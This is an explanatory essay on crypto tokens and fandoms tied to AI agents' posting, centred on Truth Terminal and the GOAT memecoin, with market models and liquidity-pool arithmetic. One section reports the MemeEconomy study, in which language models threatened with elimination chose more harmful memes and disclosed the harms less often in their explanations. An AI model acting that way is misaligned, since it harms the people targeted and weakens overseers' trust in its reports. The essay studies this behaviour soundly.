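# Tokens, Fandoms and Brands That Depend on an AI Agent Continuing to Post

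## What these assets are, and the case of Truth Terminal

Some tokens, fandoms and brands are worth money mainly because an artificial intelligence (AI) agent keeps publishing. An AI agent is a program that acts with some independence and is built on a language model, which generates text. The agents covered here each run a social media account, a video stream or a chat service under one persona. An agent's narrative output is everything it publishes under that persona, including posts, streams, stories and conversations. When the persona draws enough attention, people trade crypto tokens that carry its name or its jokes, form fan communities around it, or pay to advertise with it. People who have put money into these assets can lose much of it if the output stops, and many have no agreement with whoever runs the agent.

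Tokens are the clearest case, because a market prices them at every moment. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and its owner can transfer it to anyone. Some tokens give their owners a right to a service or a share of income, but a memecoin gives no claim on earnings, and people buy it because of a joke, a character or a story. Shanahan and Singler write in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) that a memecoin's success typically depends on the internet "lore" behind it. In October 2024, traders began buying a memecoin whose lore came from a bot that was still adding to that lore.

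### From recorded conversations to a posting bot

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, created the bot Truth Terminal, which some accounts call Terminal of Truths, in 2024. It grew out of his earlier experiment, the Infinite Backrooms, in which he let pairs of copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talk to each other in endless loops. According to Walker's BBC feature *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), one conversation, with some goading from Ayrey, produced a text called the "Gnosis of Goatse". Goatse is an extreme sexual image from a 1999 website that pranksters tricked their friends into opening. The text presented the image as a divine revelation at the centre of an invented religion.

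Ayrey then fine-tuned Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download, by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Accounts of this text differ slightly. Shanahan and Singler trace it to the conversations between the two copies of Claude. Walker describes transcripts of Ayrey's own talks with Claude Opus, which he had used as a kind of diary. In Walker's account, Ayrey also used these talks to try to coax Claude into saying things it should not. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that perhaps 500 megabytes had been enough for the fine-tuned model to pick up his way of seeing the world.

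Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024. Ayrey's program World Interface lets the model open applications, browse the web and read its social media feed. The model generates replies to what it finds there but cannot publish them by itself. Ayrey looks through them and tries to choose the one that best represents the model's intent. If the model comes close to something truly harmful, such as inciting a riot, he prompts it for more options.

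In July 2024 the bot had a public exchange with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which it asked for money to cover hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin, which he later described on his podcast as a grant with no strings attached. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, the bot had also pitched him its own token, which only people who had engaged with the bot enough would be able to buy. In response, users hoping to qualify interacted with the account repeatedly, so some of its audience was there for a token before one existed.

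### A stranger launches GOAT

That autumn the bot announced "a new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and said it would keep writing about it until it became real. On 10 October an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts about Goatse with a link to a new memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). CoinDesk (2024) reported that someone had made it for less than $2 on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain. CoinGecko's price listing, *Goatseus Maximus*, identifies the creator only by a Pump.fun user name.

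Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the new coin, GOAT, and compared the answers. He said nearly all were endorsements, and he approved the post. The bot began promoting GOAT on 11 October, and Ayrey praised it too.

Market capitalisation, the usual measure of what followed, is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. GOAT has very close to one billion tokens in circulation, so a price of one cent gives it a market capitalisation of about $10 million. Buyers need not have paid that much in total, because a single small trade at a new price revalues every token. CoinDesk put GOAT's market capitalisation at just over $1.8 million before the bot's first post about it and at $300 million on 16 October.

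The coin's market capitalisation rose some ninetyfold, to $1.8 million, before the bot endorsed it. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists a lowest price of $0.0000195, on 10 October, which implies a starting market capitalisation of roughly $20,000. Presumably the early buyers were betting that the bot, which had been writing about Goatseus Maximus, would like a coin of that name.

Other people then sent the bot money. A wallet is a blockchain address and the secret key needed to spend what the address contains. Anyone who knows the address can look up its balance or send tokens to it, even uninvited. Traders often give a memecoin to the public figure it refers to, hoping for a mention that will lift the price, and they did so here. About a week after the endorsement, the bot's public wallet contained more than $500,000 in crypto, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a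 viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, by the philosopher Lazar (2024), dates the bot's first million to 20 October. The wallet's value reached tens of millions of dollars in early 2025.

By then GOAT was a reflexive asset, meaning that its price affected the beliefs and events that set that price. The bot's posts had made the coin valuable, which had made the bot rich and famous and given people more reason to read its posts.

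### Who did what

Several people took part in what headlines described as an AI making itself a millionaire. The model wrote the posts and came up with the name Goatseus Maximus. An unknown person created the token, GOAT. Whoever creates a token is its issuer, and an issuer may have no connection with the agent the token refers to. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot made GOAT, and CoinDesk also attributes it to someone else. Ayrey is the operator, meaning he runs the agent and can switch it off. He chose among the model's outputs and approved the endorsement. The third parties who bought GOAT and own it are its holders. CoinMarketCap counts about 75,900 of them, though one person can use several wallets.

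Sources disagree about how much of this the bot did on its own. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* describes a system that can post without human intervention. Ayrey told Walker that it cannot tweet without him, and that leaving it entirely to itself would be easy but "irresponsible". His word deserves more weight here because he runs the system and the admission makes it look less remarkable. His further claim that he only passes on what the model wants ("I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet") is much harder to check. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* points out that hundreds of people had been pushing their own tokens at the bot for months, and guesses that Ayrey nudged it towards Andreessen. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reports that Ayrey credited the bot with building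 a website for GOAT and helping to register its domain, but that the bot had done neither.

The newsletter amistrongeryet raised a more general doubt, arguing that the affair was a story about crypto and less interesting as a story about AI. The argument has considerable merit, since memecoins had risen and collapsed for years without language models, and human traders put up the money. But the bot also posted new material dozens of times a day, as a character people wanted to hear from, which most memecoins lack. Blockworks noticed buyers telling themselves that this coin, unlike millions of others, had been "months in the making by AI agents", so for them the authorship was part of what they were paying for.

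### The price from 2024 to late 2026

GOAT passed $1 billion about a month after its launch. Its price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, and by 19 December Fortune (2024) was already calling it old news. By October 2025 it had fallen about 94 per cent from that peak. *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week* (Edgeman, 2026) and *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)* (Walen, 2026) are routine market notes. CoinGecko's listing is undated, but it shows a 28 per cent change over thirty days. This is consistent with a fall from Walen's September figure, which suggests the listing dates from late October.

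| Date | Market capitalisation of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bot's posts of 11 October 2024 | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 16 October 2024 | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| Little more than a week after launch | over $500 million | Shanahan and Singler |
| November 2024 (peak) | $1.3 billion | Fortune |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | Fortune |
| October 2025 | about $80 million | Walker |
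| 25 June 2026 | $12.3 million | Edgeman |
| 25 September 2026 | $19.5 million | Walen |
| Probably late October 2026 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

Someone who bought at the top and still had the tokens in autumn 2026 had lost about 99 per cent.

In October 2025, Walker found that Truth Terminal had nearly 250,000 followers and often posted dozens of times a day, while Ayrey was setting up a non-profit to own its assets. Press coverage has since thinned out, and it does not establish whether the account still posts that often in late 2026. Most of the fall in GOAT's price happened while Truth Terminal was still posting. Regular posts did not keep the price up once interest had faded, so GOAT's decline does not show how much value a token loses when its agent stops posting.

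### Tokens, fandoms and brands

A token is only one kind of asset whose value can depend on a persona. It has a public price, and a holder who loses faith can sell within seconds if there is a buyer.

A fandom consists of the people who follow a character and the time, attachment and sometimes money, such as subscription fees, that they give it. None of this can be resold, so there is no market price to reflect the loss when the character goes quiet. Followers who have paid count as holders in the same sense as token buyers. Those who have given only their time have no financial stake, though they may well mind the loss more than traders do.

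A brand earns licensing and advertising income from a character's name, look or voice. The operator or a company usually owns it, and business partners commit money in advance because they expect the character to still be in public view next season. When the agent stops posting, the losses are cancelled campaigns and unsold goods.

Truth Terminal has attracted both a token, GOAT, and a fandom on X, many of whose members came for the jokes and never bought a coin. Fabian Stelzer, the founder of an AI company, compared the interest in the bot to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief", which is a fair description of a fandom. A brand is harder to identify. Two venture capital firms and an independent investor fund Ayrey's research laboratory, Upward Spiral Research. The bot's fame probably helped the laboratory raise money, but its investors are backing more than a character.

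### The silence test

Plenty of assets have some link to an AI agent without depending on it. One question sorts them: if the agent fell silent tomorrow and everything else stayed the same, would the value largely go? The answer can be put as a fraction, the residual value:

residual value = value after the output ends ÷ value just before it ends

An asset counts as one of those described here if the fraction is low, say below a half. The cut-off is a convention, and the fraction is an estimate, since nobody observes the same asset with and without its agent.

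The condition that everything else stays the same matters because agents tend to go quiet at bad moments, when the operator has run out of money, a scandal has broken or the whole crypto market is falling, and any of these would lower the price by itself. Silence also has to mean that the persona stops posting, whatever happens to the model behind it. Holders would see no interruption if Ayrey replaced the Llama model with a newer one and followers noticed no difference, but they would see the agent as having stopped if he kept the old model running on a private machine and published none of its output.

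In the autumn of 2024 GOAT very probably met the test. It had no earnings and no product, its name and story came from the bot, and investors were studying each new post for an advantage. More than 99 per cent of its value on 16 October had appeared since the bot began posting about it. That percentage overstates the bot's share, because a rising price attracts buyers by itself and Ayrey was also promoting the coin. It also doesn't show how much value would disappear if the bot stopped, since people could still read the old posts and the story of a coin dreamed up by an AI would still be true. But traders who scrutinise every post are buying in expectation of the next one, which an archive can't provide.

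The answer for late 2026 is less clear. The remaining $14 million has lasted through two years of fading attention, and some of it may belong to people who no longer read the bot. According to CoinGecko, the trading volume in GOAT perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price without owning the token, is 28 times that of the token itself. Much of that trading could probably continue for a while without new posts. An asset can therefore depend on its agent much less at some times than at others. It can also gain another source of attention, as the memecoin Dogecoin did with the billionaire Elon Musk, whose support has repeatedly put it in the news.

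A share in a software firm fails the test because it is a claim on profits from customers who pay for a working product. If the firm's marketing chatbot stopped posting, the share price would barely move. An investment of any legal form would pass if the firm's only product was conversation with one artificial character, because customers would be paying for the agent's output.

A finished novel also fails this test, because anyone who owns a copy still has the whole book if the author retires or dies. An unfinished serial is closer to GOAT, at least for readers who have paid in advance for the remaining instalments.

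## How an agent's posts and a token's price feed each other

People who bought GOAT in October 2024 did so partly because they expected Truth Terminal's future posts to attract more buyers, who would raise the price. This process is a loop with four steps.

The agent posts about the token. Followers read the post and repeat it, and X shows it to people who do not follow the account. Some of these readers buy. A new memecoin usually trades against a small reserve of money, and a formula raises the price with every purchase, so even modest buying can raise it a lot. Websites then list the token among the day's biggest gainers, reporters write about it, and holders reply to the agent with charts and jokes about their profits. An agent that reads its own feed, as Truth Terminal does, can use all this in its next post, which goes out to a larger audience than the last one.

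The loop also works in reverse. When the price falls, holders have less reason to repeat the posts, reporters lose interest and each new post reaches fewer buyers. A rise across the whole crypto market or one large purchase can also start the loop without a post, so it is hard to establish how much of a token's price is due to the posts.

### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The investor George Soros has argued since the 1980s that all financial markets work partly in this way. *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from two propositions. Fallibility means that people never perfectly understand a situation they take part in. Reflexivity means that their imperfect views change the situation, because they act on them.

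Soros says thinking has two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, so the world shapes their views. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world to suit themselves, so their views shape it. When they do both at once, the facts stop being an independent check on what they believe. In Soros's example, "It is raining" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" may change how the listener behaves, and the response may change whether the speaker still means it. A trader's claim that a coin is going to a billion dollars is like "I love you" because it comes closer to the truth as more people act on it.

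Soros argued that market prices can change the earnings they are supposed to reflect. A company whose shares are overpriced can issue new ones and use the money to raise its earnings per share temporarily. A memecoin has no earnings, so its price instead affects how much attention it gets and how much money is available to run the agent. This effect is more direct than it is for a company, because a rise in the memecoin's price becomes part of its story immediately, while a company has to raise money and use it before its business improves.

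Negative feedback brings people's views and the facts closer together, while positive feedback drives them further apart and cannot go on forever. According to Soros, a bubble needs a real trend and a misconception about that trend. In a housing boom, the trend is easier credit, and the misconception is that house values do not depend on how easily people can borrow. For an agent token, the trend might be growing public interest in AI characters, and the misconception might be that people would follow this character just as closely if its token were worthless. Soros also describes a twilight period near the end, when people keep buying even though they no longer believe in the boom.

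The theory applies only to situations with thinking participants, and Soros asks whether a computerised trading program could be one. The theory applies to GOAT either way, because its traders and its operator are thinking participants.

The main objection from economists is that sensible buyers would never let such a loop start. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, considered traders who make the best use of what they know, including what they know about each other. Trading an asset that pays nothing only moves money between them, so if one trader expects to gain, another should expect to lose and will refuse to trade. A buyer who plans to resell at a higher price needs another buyer with the same plan, and they cannot all succeed. Tirole concludes that rational expectations rule out this kind of speculation and that price bubbles depend on short-sighted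 traders.

The argument holds under its own assumptions, but Tirole also names exceptions, one of which is that traders may start out with different beliefs. This exception fits memecoins well, since buyers of a coin about an AI's invented religion probably don't all agree on its prospects. Soros rejects the assumptions altogether because he thinks traders' mistakes are often biased in the same direction and so do not cancel out. This seems right for memecoins, but a theory that allows for any mistake can explain almost any price chart afterwards. Soros concedes that reflexivity does not meet the philosopher Karl Popper's standard for a scientific theory, though he thinks the rival theory fails it too. He also concedes that much depends on whether anyone can model the feedback properly.

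### How far one push travels

A very simple model shows why the strength of the feedback matters so much. Suppose that a post raises a token's price by 10 per cent, and that each rise attracts enough attention to cause a further rise k times as large. If k is 0.6, the first 10 points bring 6 more, those bring 3.6, then 2.16, and so on. For any k below 1, the sum is

total rise = 10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − k) per cent

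which comes to 25 per cent at k = 0.6. (Every step counts in points of the starting price, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The total grows quickly as k approaches 1. It is 50 per cent at k = 0.8 and 100 per cent at k = 0.9. Once k reaches 1, every rise brings another at least as large, and the price climbs until buyers run out. People who bought only because it was climbing then have a reason to sell, and the same multiplication works on the way down.

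An agent's posts supply some of the pushes, and the agent may also raise k by turning each price rise into a new joke or prophecy. If its silence lowered k from 0.75 to 0.5, a 10 per cent push from another source would raise the price by a total of 20 per cent instead of 40.

Nobody seems to have estimated k for an agent token, but researchers have measured something similar in larger markets. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) used a model of earthquakes in which every shock can set off aftershocks. The model's branching ratio is the average number of further price changes that one price change triggers directly. A burst of trading dies out if the ratio is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. The ratio also equals the share of all price changes that the market generates by itself. At a ratio of 0.6, one outside event leads to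 1.5 further changes on average, so the market generates 1.5 of every 2.5 changes, or 60 per cent. In futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, they found that this share rose from about 30 per cent in 1998 to more than 70 per cent from 2007.

*Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (Çağlar, Güldoğan and Swishchuk, 2026) estimates a branching ratio of 0.75 for Bitcoin from twelve days of trading in April 2021. It also cites an earlier estimate of about 0.8 for BitMEX, a crypto exchange, in spring 2019.

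These figures make strong feedback in crypto markets plausible, but they do not give a value for k. The branching ratio counts price changes regardless of size or direction, and most of the triggering it picks up happens within seconds or minutes, while a post may take hours to become news. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) warns that assuming a constant flow of outside events makes the ordinary busy hours of the day look like feedback. Çağlar and colleagues make that assumption, so 0.75 may be an overestimate. The rise in the S&P 500 figure is also in doubt. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) repeated the measurement with time windows that shrank as trading got faster, and the ratio stayed roughly level.

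People reacting to each other can also look just like people reacting to the same thing. *Fuji* (2026) examined 656 sudden bursts of demand on the blockchain Robinhood Chain and fitted two models to their timing. In one, each burst makes the next more likely. In the other, an outside event sets off several bursts that don't affect each other. Both models beat the baseline error score of 0.408. The outside-event model scored lower, at 0.268 against 0.312, but the gap was too small to rule out either. Similarly, if a hundred people buy an agent's token within ten minutes of a post, they may all have read the post, or a few may have read it and the rest followed the price.

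### What a holder needs to earn if the agent might stop

The feedback model leaves out the possibility that the agent stops posting. Stopping risk is the chance that it stops in a given period, and a holder who takes this risk into account will want a higher return while the posts continue. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson worked out the basic reasoning in 1982 for bubbles that may collapse at any moment, and it is easy to adapt to an agent.

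Let h be the stopping risk in one month and q the residual value. Let g be the price growth in a month when the agent keeps posting, and r the return that the holder requires. A dollar of the token turns into 1 + g dollars with probability 1 − h, and into q dollars with probability h. Holding it pays only if

(1 − h)(1 + g) + hq ≥ 1 + r

If holders require a return of 1 per cent a month, the expected price after a month must be 1.01 times the current price. With a 5 per cent risk that the agent stops and a residual value of 0.1 if it does, that outcome contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, so the outcome in which the agent continues must contribute the other 1.005. Dividing by 0.95, the probability that it continues, gives 1.058, so the price must grow by about 5.8 per cent in every month that the agent survives.

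| Chance of stopping each month | Growth needed if a tenth of the value survives | Growth needed if half survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% a month | 1.5% a month |
| 5% | 5.8% a month | 3.7% a month |
| 10% | 11.1% a month | 6.7% a month |
| 20% | 23.8% a month | 13.8% a month |

Growth of 5.8 per cent a month nearly doubles a price in a year, and 23.8 per cent multiplies it by about 13. At the higher rate, a token worth $10 million would be worth more than $21 billion after three years, if the agent lasted that long. *Bubble Economics* (2023), a survey of the theory, concludes that bubbles with a high chance of collapse cannot exist, because the growth needed to compensate for the risk would push prices beyond what new buyers can afford. Traders still buy tokens that seem likely to fail within weeks, presumably because they underestimate the risk, expect to sell within hours, or enjoy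 the gamble.

The model also partly answers Tirole. According to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, Blanchard and Watson concluded that bubbles of this kind are compatible with rational expectations. Investors can be certain that the bubble will end without knowing when, and its growth compensates them for the risk in the meantime. This works only while new buyers keep arriving, so an agent that attracts them by posting every day is useful to holders.

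Bad news about the agent can lower the price long before the agent stops posting. Suppose holders expect the price to grow 5.8 per cent in a month if the agent keeps posting. They then learn something, perhaps that the operator has run short of money, that raises the risk of it stopping from 5 to 20 per cent. Their expected return for the month falls from a gain of 1 per cent to a loss of about 13 per cent. Many will sell immediately, while the agent is still posting.

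Blanchard and Watson suggested that a bubble's chance of survival could vary, for instance with its age or with economic news. An agent's chance of survival could vary with the price of its token. An agent's treasury is the tokens and money held in its name or for its upkeep. If much of the treasury is in the agent's own token, a fall in the price leaves less to pay for computing. The risk that the agent will stop posting then rises, which gives holders a reason to sell, and their selling lowers the price further.

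The risk that Truth Terminal would stop posting was probably not the main problem for GOAT's holders. In the eleven months after its peak, the coin lost more than a fifth of its value each month on average, although Truth Terminal was still posting. When growth is that negative, the condition fails even if the agent is certain to keep posting.

### Evidence that posts move prices

Research on endorsements by people offers a starting point. *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025), a paper on political memecoins, summarises several earlier studies. White and Wilkoff found that celebrity endorsements helped crypto projects meet higher fundraising goals when they first sold tokens to the public. Benton and Philips found that negative views in Donald Trump's Twitter posts during his first presidency made the Mexican peso more volatile against the dollar. Zhang and Mani found that Dogecoin's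 volatility responds more to good shocks than to bad ones, as one would expect if price rises attract attention.

Together these findings make it likely that a well-known account can move a token's price, but a simple comparison of endorsed and unendorsed tokens exaggerates the effect. Celebrities and their agents may pick projects that were going to do well anyway. A study of GOAT that began at Truth Terminal's endorsement would also miss the price rise before it, and would attribute to the post any later rise that was already under way.

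In *Names without information*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by studying a market where tokens differ little except in name. They collected all 458,174 standard tokens launched between February and June 2026 on four.meme, a website similar to Pump.fun. These tokens run on the same code, have the same fixed supply and pay their owners nothing. They scored each name's appeal, taking account of how easy it was to read, whether it referred to something people already knew and how many similar names were in use.

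Cao and colleagues found that most of the link between a token's name and its chance of attracting an outside buyer disappeared once they allowed for who had created the token and the minute of its launch. Before that adjustment, 52.8 per cent of tokens in the tenth with the most appealing names attracted an outside buyer within an hour, against 34.9 per cent in the tenth with the least appealing. After it, a name one standard deviation more appealing raised the chance by only 0.29 percentage points, and in a second sample they had set aside for checking, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People who choose good names evidently do other things that attract buyers.

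The money that arrived in the first hour strongly predicted how high a token's market capitalisation would climb and whether the token would raise enough to move to an open exchange. The token's name added almost nothing to the prediction. This is consistent with attention raising the price, although early money may also reflect promotion that the data do not show. Among names that someone else copied within thirty days, the typical first copy appeared 1.1 minutes after the original. Names that drew more early money tended to be copied sooner, but each reuse of a name brought in less.

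Cao and colleagues conclude that a name works as a focal point, an easy signal of where other buyers will look. They did not study AI agents, but their result suggests that an agent's posts might add a signal that is harder to copy. Anyone can copy the name Goatseus Maximus in a minute, but Truth Terminal's next post will not be about the copy.

In the half of the sample that Cao and colleagues analysed first, some outside buyers lost a total of $143.9 million within thirty days of launch. Other outside buyers gained $136.2 million, and the tokens' creators gained $7 million on their own holdings. The average purchase by an outside buyer lost 13.3 per cent, and the last people to buy a token did 36 percentage points worse than the first. Tirole's rational traders would not have bought these tokens unless they regarded the loss as the price of entertainment.

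#### Zerebro and the claim of hyperstition

Promoters of agent tokens often make a stronger claim, that a story can become true by spreading. They call this hyperstition. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, 2024), which lists an OpenAI model as its second author, credits the term to the philosopher Nick Land. Yu developed Zerebro, an agent that posted on Twitter, Telegram and the smaller network Warpcast. Zerebro's training text included conversations from Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms.

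Yu gave Zerebro a wallet with a little of Solana's currency and software that lets a model operate a computer through its screen. In Yu's account, Zerebro filled in the form on Pump.fun, launched a token and then promoted it with memes on all three networks. The token reached a market capitalisation of $13 million "within a short period". Yu attributes this to the spread of the memes, posts that tied the token to popular stories, and the agent's conversations with online communities.

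This may well be an accurate description of what the agent did, but it is weak evidence for hyperstition, because Yu had an interest in the result and compared the token with nothing else. The paper is dated 29 October 2024, less than three weeks after the launch of GOAT, when traders were already looking for the next AI coin. A token with an agent's name and no posts might have done well that month. The paper also reports on a single success, which leaves out the tokens that failed. On four.meme, 99.6 per cent of the tokens never raised enough money to reach an open exchange, and many of them presumably had promoters who also hoped their story would come true.

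Hyperstition also adds little to Soros's theory as an explanation. Both describe beliefs that change the facts. But Soros expects the beliefs to be partly wrong and the process to reverse, while hyperstition covers only the part in which the story comes true.

#### The hack of Ayrey's account

In late October 2024 someone hijacked Ayrey's own X account and used it to endorse a new token, whose market capitalisation then reached about $25 million. This is better evidence of an endorser's influence than Yu's promotion, because the endorsement was false and neither Ayrey nor the bot could have picked the token for its promise. It therefore avoids the main weakness of the celebrity studies, where the endorser's influence is hard to separate from their judgement.

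The case is still not an experiment, because the hacker chose to post at the height of interest in Truth Terminal and may have bought some of the token to start the rise. The posts also came from the operator's account, so they are clearer evidence of a trusted name's influence than of any special influence of model-written text. This is uncomfortable for operators because it implies that a single sentence from the right account can move millions of dollars, whether or not the agent had any part in it.

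### From the price back to the posts

There has been much less research on how the price changes what the agent posts, but it could do so in several ways. Replies to the agent fill up with talk of the token, and a model that reads them will tend to write about it too. A valuable treasury pays for better hardware and new projects, which give the agent more to post about. An operator who chooses among drafts, as Ayrey does, may prefer the ones that please token holders, perhaps unintentionally.

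Some designers have written rules under which a token's price directly determines whether its agent keeps posting. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network in which each agent has its own token. When the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can produce two "child" agents, and the token's holders vote on what the children will be like. When the valuation falls below a certain level, the agent "dies" and the money left in its wallet goes to its parent. In the stopping-risk model, this means h jumps to 100 per cent at a known price, which gives holders a reason to sell as the price approaches it. The paper explains how the system is meant to work but does not measure whether the agents' posts changed as a result.

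*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test what language models post when their survival depends on a financial target. In each round, a model read a news article and a forum discussion about a real viral event, then chose one of several existing memes and an online community to post it in. It earned karma, a score that imitates Reddit votes. Some of the memes were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mockery of people's disability or ethnicity, invented claims about public figures or calls for violence. The instructions included a warning that moderators might remove harmful memes.

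Ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller open models, played under ordinary instructions and again under pressure. The pressure instructions included a higher karma target, a threat to eliminate the model if it missed the target, and a claim that the model was to blame for a run of recent losses. All ten chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 went from 39 to 61 per cent, and the smallest increase, for Mistral Small, was from 31 to 38 per cent. The increase appeared in the first round, before the models had lost anything.

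Sakib and colleagues then varied each part of the pressure separately, using three of the models and the same 33 events each time. Urging the models to earn as much karma as possible did not increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target alone. Adding the elimination rule, even in calm wording, raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 17 percentage points, but a separate, rougher test had also pointed to the elimination rule.

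In the simulation, the best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best funny one, after accounting for the risk of removal. When all ten models competed in a tournament, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes finished at the top. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models overestimated how much offensive material would earn. That may be less of a mistake in the memecoin market, since Truth Terminal became famous through an obscene image.

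Pressure also changed how the models explained their choices. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it picked a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43 per cent of the time. The measure is crude because it only searches the explanation for words on a fixed list, and it agreed only moderately with other models' ratings of the same passages. Still, the result suggests that an operator who relies on an agent's stated reasons would get less warning when money is tight.

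In another variation, the model advised a client and had no stake of its own, yet it chose harmful memes even more often, by an average of 9 points. A wish to survive therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and an agent might behave the same way for an operator whose business depends on the token.

Sakib and colleagues' conclusion that punishment does not deter models needs more caution. They base this on models choosing harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent after a round without one. But moderators mostly remove harmful memes, so the models that choose them most often account for most of the removals. The gap could therefore arise even if every model became slightly more careful after a penalty.

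The researchers changed the instructions and kept the events the same, so the experiment shows that the instructions affected which memes the models chose. However, the stakes were simulated points, and the models picked from finished memes instead of writing their own posts. If the result carries over to tokens, a falling price alone would have little effect on an agent's posts, since simply demanding more karma had no clear effect in the experiment. The price would matter once the agent's instructions made its survival depend on it, which would be true of an agent on Spore.fun if someone told it the platform's rules.

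To show that a token's price had changed a live agent's posts, a researcher would have to compare the posts before and after price moves unrelated to the agent, such as a sudden fall in Bitcoin. The researcher would also need the drafts that the operator rejected, since a change in the published posts could come from the model or from the operator's choices among its outputs.

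## How much money holders can actually lose

GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at $1.3 billion in November 2024. If Truth Terminal had gone silent at the peak, the press would probably have reported losses of about that much, but holders could never have sold their tokens for anything close to it. The latest price holds only for the next small sale, and what the remaining tokens would fetch depends on how much money buyers have made available.

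### How a liquidity pool sets the price

Most new tokens trade against a liquidity pool, a reserve of two assets with which anyone can trade at a price that follows a formula. One asset is the token. The other is usually a better-known cryptocurrency such as SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but dollars make the arithmetic easier to follow. The commonest formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

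money in the pool × tokens in the pool = constant

A seller adds tokens to the pool and takes out just enough money to keep the product of the two amounts in the pool the same. The price at any moment is the money in the pool divided by the tokens in it, so every sale lowers the price for the next seller.

Suppose a pool holds $1 million and 10 million tokens and charges no trading fees. The price is $0.10, so a total supply of 1 billion tokens has a market capitalisation of $100 million. The pool keeps the product of its dollar and token balances constant, here at 1 million × 10 million, or 10 trillion. The agent then stops posting, and holders sell 90 million tokens. The pool now contains 100 million tokens, so it must contain 10 trillion ÷ 100 million, or $100,000. The sellers have received the other $900,000, an average of $0.01 per token. The new price is $100,000 ÷ 100 million, or $0.001,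 and the market capitalisation is $1 million. It has fallen by $99 million, although the pool never held more than $1 million.

| Tokens sold so far | Total paid to sellers | Money left in the pool | Price | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 | $100 million |
| 10 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0.025 | $25 million |
| 90 million | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0.001 | $1 million |
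| 990 million | $990,000 | $10,000 | $0.00001 | $10,000 |

Holders who sell early receive far more per token than those who sell late. The first 10 million tokens sold bring in $500,000, while the last 900 million bring in a total of $90,000. If every holder sold, they would receive $990,000 for tokens with a listed value of $99 million.

The formula also overstates gains. A $10,000 purchase in the original pool raises the price by about 2 per cent, which adds $2 million to the market capitalisation. Buyers therefore never paid most of the $100 million.

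Holders can take out no more than the pool contains, but they may already have lost more than that. For example, if buyers paid in $50 million over the past year while earlier sellers took out $49 million, the pool would hold only $1 million.

A popular token trades in several pools and on exchanges where people post offers to buy, so holders may be able to get more money than one pool contains. They may also get less, because whoever owns the reserves in a pool can sometimes withdraw them. *Valuation, Liquidity Price, and Stability of Cryptocurrencies* (2018) gives a reason to expect few buyers after a crash. When a stock market bubble bursts, investors eventually buy shares that look cheap compared with the companies' earnings, but a cryptocurrency has no earnings, so no price looks cheap by that measure.

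### Bonding curves

A new token has no pool because nobody has put money into one. Launch sites get round this with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the token's price as people buy more. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve on Pump.fun, the site where GOAT began. The site creates 1 billion tokens and offers about 793 million for sale. The curve uses the same constant-product rule as an ordinary pool, but starts with 30 imaginary SOL so that the initial price is above zero.

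When buyers have paid in 85 real SOL, the token "graduates". The 85 SOL and the remaining 207 million tokens move into an ordinary pool, and the imaginary SOL no longer count toward the price. By then the price is almost 15 times its starting level, so late buyers pay more even if nobody manipulates the market. Leaving fees aside, the first SOL spent buys about 35 million tokens, and the last SOL before graduation buys about 2.5 million.

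At graduation, the token's market capitalisation is about 411 SOL, nearly five times the money in its pool. The gap widens as the price rises, because the money in a constant-product pool grows only with the square root of the price. If the price rises a hundredfold, the pool holds ten times as much money and the market capitalisation is 48 times the pool. At $200 per SOL, roughly the rate in September 2025, a token that climbed to $100 million with only its original pool would have about $600,000 in it. The example above, with $1 million in the pool, is somewhat generous.

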